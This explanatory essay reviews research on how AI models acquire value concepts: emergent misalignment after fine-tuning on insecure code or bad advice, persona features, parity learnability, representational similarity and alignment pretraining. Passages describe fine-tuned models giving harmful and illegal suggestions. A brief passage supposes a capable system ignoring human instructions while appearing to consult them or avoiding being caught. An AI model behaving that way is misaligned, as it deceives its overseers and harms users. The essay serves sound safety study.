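Wang and colleagues think that training brings out a character, or persona, rather than an abstract concept of badness. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after harmful training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

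Several of the other features concern sarcasm and satire. One of the sarcasm features led to factual errors, while the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. This is evidence against the model having a single concept of good and bad, since a model that had moved towards "bad" should get worse in both ways.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A villain in a story is cruel, dishonest and power-hungry at once, so grouping these traits together helps a model continue such stories. The persona and evaluative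 readings therefore overlap, because a model may have learned what bad conduct has in common largely from the characters who engage in it.

Giordani offers a different explanation, that harmful fine-tuning mostly wears away earlier safety training. The model he tested that was trained on insecure code assigned a harmful sentence about the same probability as the base model did, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower one. But Wang and colleagues found just as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had much less safety training to wear away. Drake and Eberstadt measured both drift back towards the base model and movement along the persona direction in the same models. The drift was large but also occurred in models that were not misaligned, whereas the movement along the persona direction was specific to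 the misaligned ones. Erosion therefore probably happens, but it does not explain why only some kinds of training cause broad misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a general direction exists. They argue that bad behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data, as any learned behaviour would. They measured how far the original model's activity on each of 822 questions that could be answered harmfully was from its average activity on the training questions. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and data. They calculated this from average scores for groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, so distance probably predicts single answers less well.

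Li and colleagues also rewrote training data in a different format without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. The change of format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The evaluative reading does not easily explain this reduction, because bad advice is equally bad in either format.

Their comparison of directions is a more direct challenge. For one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, close to Soligo's figures, but those from medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The shared direction therefore seems to cover various kinds of bad advice but not insecure code, where Betley and colleagues first found the effect.

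The training method also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code by adjusting a small set of added weights, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they adjusted all the weights on the same data, only 0.3% were. They think a model with little room to change takes the shortcut of adopting a persona, while one with more room can learn just the narrow task. This fits the idea that training can shift a broad concept, but it also means that the data alone do not determine whether the concept shifts.

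Such a shift can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. The harmful training had evidently changed which behaviour the model produced without removing its ability to behave well.

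Blocking the shift in advance is less reliable. Drake and Eberstadt tried to protect a model during training on bad medical advice by steering it away from the persona direction. Its misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering in random directions caused no increase. They suggest that the persona was only part of a more spread-out change in this case, so the model learned to produce harmful answers in other ways.

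## Architecture or training data as the main limit, from 2022

Training a model on the same insecure code had different effects depending on how many of its weights researchers adjusted, so the examples alone did not determine what it learned. Researchers still disagree about whether training data or architecture is the main limit, and some think the training objective matters more than either.

### Would any good learner find the same concepts?

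John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. It holds that most things have short summaries that are enough to predict their effects at a distance, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and machines would learn roughly the same ones. For example, a balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but someone across the room can predict what it will do from a few numbers, such as its temperature, pressure and volume, because the other details have almost no effect at that distance.

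Cruelty could be natural in this sense. A guard's cruelty leads to fear, injuries, complaints and revenge, so anyone predicting life in a prison has a reason to track it. Fairness is a harder case, because to predict how the two sisters will quarrel over the inheritance, a machine needs the ideas of equal shares and of a reward for nursing, but it doesn't need to decide which division is fair. The hypothesis also concerns only what a machine represents, not whether it would avoid being cruel.

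In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if the models differ in training data and objective, because they all model the same world. A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog on a beach" have the same cause, so a model of images and a model of text should represent dogs in similar ways. To test this, they measured how often a picture's nearest neighbours in an image model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a text model. The overlap grew with capability but reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

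### The case for design

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, argues that predicting text is the wrong basis for intelligence because text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and acting. In 2022, he proposed a machine with several modules. One predicts the consequences of possible actions, and another, the "intrinsic cost" module, measures something like discomfort. Its designers would fix that module by hand so that learning could not alter it. Gary Marcus also wants more built-in structure. He continues Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity, and thinks networks need explicit symbols and rules alongside what they learn.

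Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, makes the argument most relevant to values. He divides the brain into a large part that learns almost everything from experience and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that is specified by genes. The large part learns what cruelty is, while the smaller part contains innate drives, including social ones that make other people's suffering unpleasant and their approval pleasant. On this view, a machine without those drives could learn every human moral concept and care about none of them. Byrnes points to psychopaths who understand moral rules but do not care about them.

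Language models often behave considerately without anything like a hypothalamus. Byrnes thinks this is largely because they imitate text written by people, who have social drives. He worries more about future systems that learn mainly by trial and error. His position is compatible with Wentworth's, because Byrnes addresses what makes a system care about a concept, while Wentworth addresses where the concept comes from.

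### The case for the objective

Networks with the same design and data can learn different things if their training objectives differ. In 2022, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many image networks with people's judgments of which objects are similar. Size and architecture made essentially no difference to how well the networks matched people, while the training data and objective each made a much larger difference. The result may not extend to values, since the judgments were about pictures of objects, but it agrees with the explanation Shani and colleagues favoured for why encoder models match people's typicality ratings better than decoders do.

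The line between a model's objective and its training data is not clear. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that most methods for aligning models work by changing the data a model in effect trains on. For example, rewarding polite answers could be described as changing either the objective or the data, because the model then learns from text in which polite answers count for more.

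### A function that a network can compute but not learn

Whichever factor matters most, a model whose design could represent a concept may still fail to learn it, because training may never find the weights that do so. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and take turns washing up, starting with Ana. Their only record has a 1 for every evening they cooked and a 0 for every evening they ate out. It is Ana's turn if the number of ones so far is even, and Ben's if it is odd. Whether it is fair to ask Ana to wash up tonight depends on this parity, and one wrong entry anywhere in the record reverses the answer.

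In mathematics, the sensitivity of a string is the number of single changes that would reverse the answer. The table compares three functions on the 32 possible strings of five digits.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of ones even? | 5 | 0 |
| First: is the first digit a one? | 1 | 0 |
| Majority: are there more ones than zeros? | 1.9 | 12 |

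Researchers have proved that some setting of a transformer's weights computes parity (whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s), yet transformers fail to learn it in practice. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. Attention mixes information from all the digits, so changing one digit in a string of 1,000 usually shifts the result by only about a thousandth. To compute parity, later steps must amplify that shift enough to reverse the answer. Only layer normalisation, which divides each list of numbers by its spread, can amplify so strongly, and it does so when the spread is almost zero. But only a very small share of weight settings bring the spread that close to zero on the right strings.

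Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights will, with probability 1, have at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with sensitivity 0 for every sufficiently large length N, where D is how many numbers represent each digit and L is the number of layers. Parity has no such strings at any length. The settings that compute it for long strings therefore have zero volume, much as a line has zero area, and random starting weights will almost certainly miss them. This is a real preference of the design, because a function chosen at random from all possible functions has at least one such string only about 63% of the time.

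The theorem also rules out "first", yet transformers learn it easily at moderate lengths. They can do so because the theorem applies only to sufficiently long strings, and nobody knows exactly how long. For strings of N digits and a transformer with the dimensions of the smaller BERT (768 numbers and 12 layers), the formula gives about N²⁷ strings. Below about 210 digits, this exceeds the number of possible strings, so the theorem cannot apply. The theorem also concerns random weights, although in experiments the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training. The trained networks learned majority reliably but never reached the right pattern for parity.

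The result suggests which value judgments should be easy for a network to learn, although Kövér and colleagues make no claims about values. Most value judgments are more like majority than parity, because changing one detail usually doesn't change the verdict. A cruel act is still cruel if the weather or the victim's name is different. A preference for functions of this kind should help a network learn "cruel", but it could make learning harder where one detail ought to reverse the verdict, such as a line in a long medical record noting that the patient has withdrawn consent.

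A model that reasons in writing can avoid part of the problem. If it keeps a running tally of whose turn it is, each step depends only on the last result and the next digit. The whole system can therefore sometimes do what the transformer doesn't learn to do in one pass.

### A limited format and a rich corpus

In *What do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2025) argues that transformers lack something people have, and that the richness of their training text makes up for it. Klein starts with the format of a representation, meaning how it is structured and what one can do with it. A list has an order, unlike a bag of Scrabble tiles. A tree has more structure than a list because it can group words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Klein takes it as established that people need something richer than a list to process language.

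Klein then looks at what stays the same when a transformer's input changes. Without position vectors, shuffling the words in the input merely shuffles the output of attention. In a decoder model, a word can use only the words before it, so what the model computes for the start of a sentence stays the same however the sentence ends. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but a reader can tell which only from the words that follow. A decoder cannot go back and change its representation of "fish". Klein concludes that transformers probably have no structure richer than a list.

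Language models might still produce good text by imitating an automaton, a simpler machine that reads one item at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. For example, an automaton following an argument between neighbours might move to "quarrel" after every insult and to "peace" after every apology. It would take 1,000 steps to process 1,000 insults and apologies. A transformer can work out all 1,000 states at once, because each depends only on the latest remark. Other researchers had shown in 2022 that such shortcuts exist for many automata. Klein suggests that a language model learns shortcuts for an automaton that could have produced its training text. The language model would then be a model of the text, and it would resemble people because they had already put so much structure into what they wrote.

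Klein admits that the argument about format is not conclusive. A decoder could store the corrected reading of "fish" at a later word, such as "giant", and in principle each word could carry a tree of everything before it, though he sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. But John Hewitt and Christopher Manning showed in 2019 that a simple transformation of BERT's embeddings recovers much of a sentence's grammatical tree. Klein could reply that containing information about a tree is different from using a tree to process the sentence, but that reply makes his claim hard to test. He also describes the paper as a draft he is not entirely happy with, and his examples come from OpenAI's first GPT model.

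He leaves open how easily transformers learn these shortcuts. This matters because even a simple automaton can be hard for a transformer to imitate on long strings. An automaton for parity, for example, needs only two states and switches between them at every 1.

### Data that allow a simpler rule

Even if the richness of the data explains what models can do, models may need more than richer data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues agree that data shape what a model learns, but argue, as MIRI had, that many datasets also fit a simpler rule than the one their makers intended.

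Part of their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. For a group of similar settings, the theory gives an approximate score:

score ≈ nℓ + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the average error, and λ measures how complicated the solution is. The learner favours the solution with the lowest score. The error term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so with enough examples a complicated, accurate solution scores lower than a simpler, less accurate one.

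Suppose a model could learn to judge kindness by a simple rule, "kind words are kind", with an error of 0.11 and a complexity of 20. It could also learn a better rule that accounts for motives and consequences, with an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 100.

| Examples | Score of simple rule | Score of better rule | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,284 | 1,921 | Simple |
| 91,000 | 10,238 | 10,242 | Almost equal |
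| 1,000,000 | 110,276 | 101,382 | Better |

With these invented numbers, the learner selects the simple rule until it has about 91,000 examples, even though the better rule fits the data more accurately throughout. If the examples never include a polite person with cruel intentions, the two rules fit equally well, and the learner selects the simple one however many examples it has.

The theory describes an ideal learner, and real training works somewhat differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and others in which small transformers approached a simpler solution first and a more complicated one later, consistent with the formula. But the simpler solution worked on new problems, while the complicated one had memorised the training problems. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead to the intended concept as well as away from it. Wentworth's hypothesis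 implies that it will often lead to the intended concept, if human concepts are the short summaries that any learner would find.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are more worried about patterns that really exist in the world. Even with no mistakes in the data, a very capable system might learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and gradually stop giving weight to their instructions while appearing to consult them. They argue for a research programme and do not test any of this on value concepts, but they do show that saying the data contain the information is different from saying the data determine the concept.

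### What a fair comparison needs

It may not even make sense to ask how much of a result comes from data and how much from design. In the earlier example, silence was respectful at a funeral but not in reply to a neighbour's greeting. Counting how many of the four combinations of speech, silence, funeral and greeting each network can get right gives the following:

| | Examples without funerals | Examples with funerals |
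|---|---|---|
| Single unit | 2 of 4 | At most 3 of 4 |
| Network with a hidden layer | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A better design does not help if the training data lacks the funerals, and better data cannot get the single unit beyond three. Because a system depends on both, the question of which matters more has no general answer, only an answer about which is limiting a particular system now.

An experiment can show whether architecture or training data is the main limit if it changes one factor and keeps the others fixed. Most comparisons between finished models, such as the one between BERT and Llama, change several factors at once. Even models released a year apart by the same company usually differ in architecture, size, data, objective and later training.

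### How far do language models agree?

If the structure of the world fixes concepts, different models should represent them similarly. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured this similarity in 16 models, from BERT to Llama-2-7B. For each model, they computed the distance between the embeddings of every pair of sentences, then checked whether these distances had the same rank order in other models. If three pairs have distances of 1, 2 and 5 in one model and 10, 30 and 40 in another, the ranks match perfectly and the correlation is 1.

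On ordinary sentences from the web, the average correlation between models was about 0.53. When Wu and Khosla counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20%, the correlation fell to about 0.31, and for the nearest 0.5% it fell to about 0.10. The models broadly agree about which sentences are far apart, such as one about tax and one about football, but agree much less about fine distinctions.

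Part of the drop may come from the method, which counted a pair as close if it was close in either model. Any pair counted as close but distant in one model therefore had to be close in the other, which lowers the correlation. A second version, which gradually counted pairs less the further apart they were, avoided this problem and showed the same pattern. Correlations also tend to fall when a comparison includes only similar items. For example, height predicts weight less well among people of nearly the same height.

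The result still matters for value concepts, because difficult moral judgments are mostly fine distinctions. Two models could both place teasing closer to cruelty than to gardening, but differ on whether it is closer to cruelty or to affection. The study did not include sentences chosen to test this.

Wu and Khosla also looked for what supports the agreement, by changing the sentences given to one of the two models:

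| Change | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording with the same meaning | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Putting the words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Changing the logic, as from "nobody is riding" to "a person is riding" | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Agreement between the models was nearly the same whether the second model received "The president advised the doctor" or "The doctor advised the president". The models may still distinguish the roles, because Wu and Khosla averaged the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, and swapping the roles may move that average only slightly compared with the distance to a sentence about bicycles. But high agreement between models is no evidence that they represent the difference between a guard humiliating a prisoner and a prisoner humiliating a guard.

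Even lists of invented words, which have no meaning or grammar, produced a correlation of 0.31, so some of the agreement does not come from shared concepts.

These "drivers" are properties of the sentences, and the study does not identify what made the models alike. Wu and Khosla trained no models, and the 16 they compared differ in architecture, size, data and objective all at once. The agreement shows that models can be broadly similar despite those differences, but not whether the similarity comes from the world or from shared training text, since models trained on the same mistaken account of a distant country would also agree about it.

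Huh's comparison of images with text is better in this respect, because a photograph and a caption have less in common. Wu and Khosla report that Fabian Gröger and colleagues rechecked it in 2026, correcting for the effects of model width and choosing the best-matching layers. After these corrections, agreement on the overall arrangement of items mostly stopped growing with model capability, but agreement on which items are neighbours still grew. This is compatible with the low agreement on close pairs, because agreement can be low and still rise as models improve.

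### Sensory and non-sensory concepts

If a model needs senses to form some concepts, as LeCun's complaint about text suggests, models trained only on text should match people worst on those concepts. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking language models to rate about 4,400 words that people had also rated. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and which parts of the body they use to act on it.

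The models came closest to people on features that have little to do with the senses or movement. They were further off on sensory features and furthest off on movement. Models also trained on images matched people better on visual features.

How good or bad something seems was among the features that text conveys well, which is fairly encouraging for value concepts. People also learn much of what they know about fairness from conversation. It is less certain how well text conveys pain and disgust, and the concept of cruelty depends on that of pain. But people who are blind from birth learn a good deal about colour from what others say, so lacking a sense doesn't necessarily prevent someone from learning a concept related to it.

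Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of training on images, because the models also differ in size, training text and later training, any of which could improve GPT-4's ratings. The improvement on visual features in particular makes images a plausible cause. To confirm this, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

### Human-like similarities and the learning of values

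Human values could be harder to learn for a system whose ordinary concepts differ from people's, because a learner extends praise and blame to cases it treats as similar. For example, a household robot told off for stealing sweets should conclude at once that it must not steal anything else. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this by examining how quickly a program learns from feedback on its actions and how many bad actions it takes along the way.

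The program predicts the score of a new action from the feedback on earlier ones:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the earlier scores, K contains the similarities among the earlier actions, and K* contains their similarities to the new one. Suppose the program has tried two unrelated actions. Stealing sweets scored 20 out of 100 and trying on a coat scored 80, or −30 and +30 measured from the midpoint of 50. Because the two are unrelated, K drops out, and the prediction for stealing a coat is just each score multiplied by its similarity:

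| Source of similarities | To stealing sweets | To trying on a coat | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, who notices the theft | 0.9 | 0.3 | 32 |
| A model that notices the coat | 0.3 | 0.9 | 68 |

The program avoids stealing the coat when it uses the person's similarities, but expects approval for stealing it when it uses the model's. Wynn and colleagues show mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that errors in K* do more harm than equally large errors in K, and they found the same in their experiments.

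They began with a simulation of 50 actions with invented moral scores. They gave the program a correct table of similarities between the actions, then replaced the scores behind some of the entries with random ones. Across more than 2,300 runs and three kinds of learner, worse tables led to lower rewards and more immoral actions. A sufficiently bad table was worse than none. Only the similarities changed, so they caused the difference. But the correct table was calculated from the moral scores themselves, so the program started with much of the information it was supposed to learn.

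For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and collected people's ratings of how moral the actions were and how similar they were to each other. They also obtained similarity tables from 16 embedding models and four versions of GPT. The program could try 25 of the actions, with up to 1,000 rounds of feedback, and then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback. Similarity tables closer to people's ratings led to higher moral scores and fewer immoral actions in both stages.

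The pattern held for a range of values, including honesty and fairness. But when the program had to learn how difficult the actions were, a more human-like table gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual, since a steep staircase is easy for one person and impossible for another. As a control, they rewarded the program according to the number of letters in each description. People's similarity judgments were not the best choice for that task, so their advantage does not extend to every task.

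The 20 models differ in size, design and data, which would normally make such a trend hard to interpret. But the program received only a model's table of similarities, so the model's other strengths could affect the result only through those similarities. Some other property of the tables might still explain part of the trend. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all the actions came from one collection about justice.

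The experiment is good evidence that human-like concepts help a system learn values from a small amount of feedback. It does not show whether such concepts come from the right design or the right data. It also does not address Byrnes's worry, because the researchers built the program to seek high moral scores. A system without that goal could use the same table to predict disapproval and avoid being caught.

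### Changing the training text

Some researchers have changed what a language model first learns from, instead of correcting the model afterwards. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues trained small models on the same text using several methods. In the most successful method, an automatic scorer marked each passage as good or bad, and the model learned to predict the text together with its mark. When later asked for text with the "good" mark, the model produced up to ten times less undesirable text than one trained in the usual way. Both models had the same design and were trained on the same passages, so the difference came from the marks, which could count as data or as part of the training objective. The model still learned what bad text is like, because it needed to tell the marks apart.

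Ordinary training text contains a lot of discussion about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or harm people. A model that learns to predict such text might come to behave like the machines in it. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly.

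Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. This is much stronger evidence about training data than a comparison between finished models, because the researchers controlled what differed. It shows that data can have a large effect in a transformer of this size, but not that data matter more than design, which the researchers did not vary.

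The result may also concern behaviour more than concepts. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines could represent treachery the same way as one trained on stories about honest machines, and differ only in how it predicts an AI system will act. Researchers could test this by having both models evaluate the same acts by people. If their evaluations matched but their own behaviour differed, the extra documents would have changed which concepts guide the model's behaviour rather than the concepts themselves.
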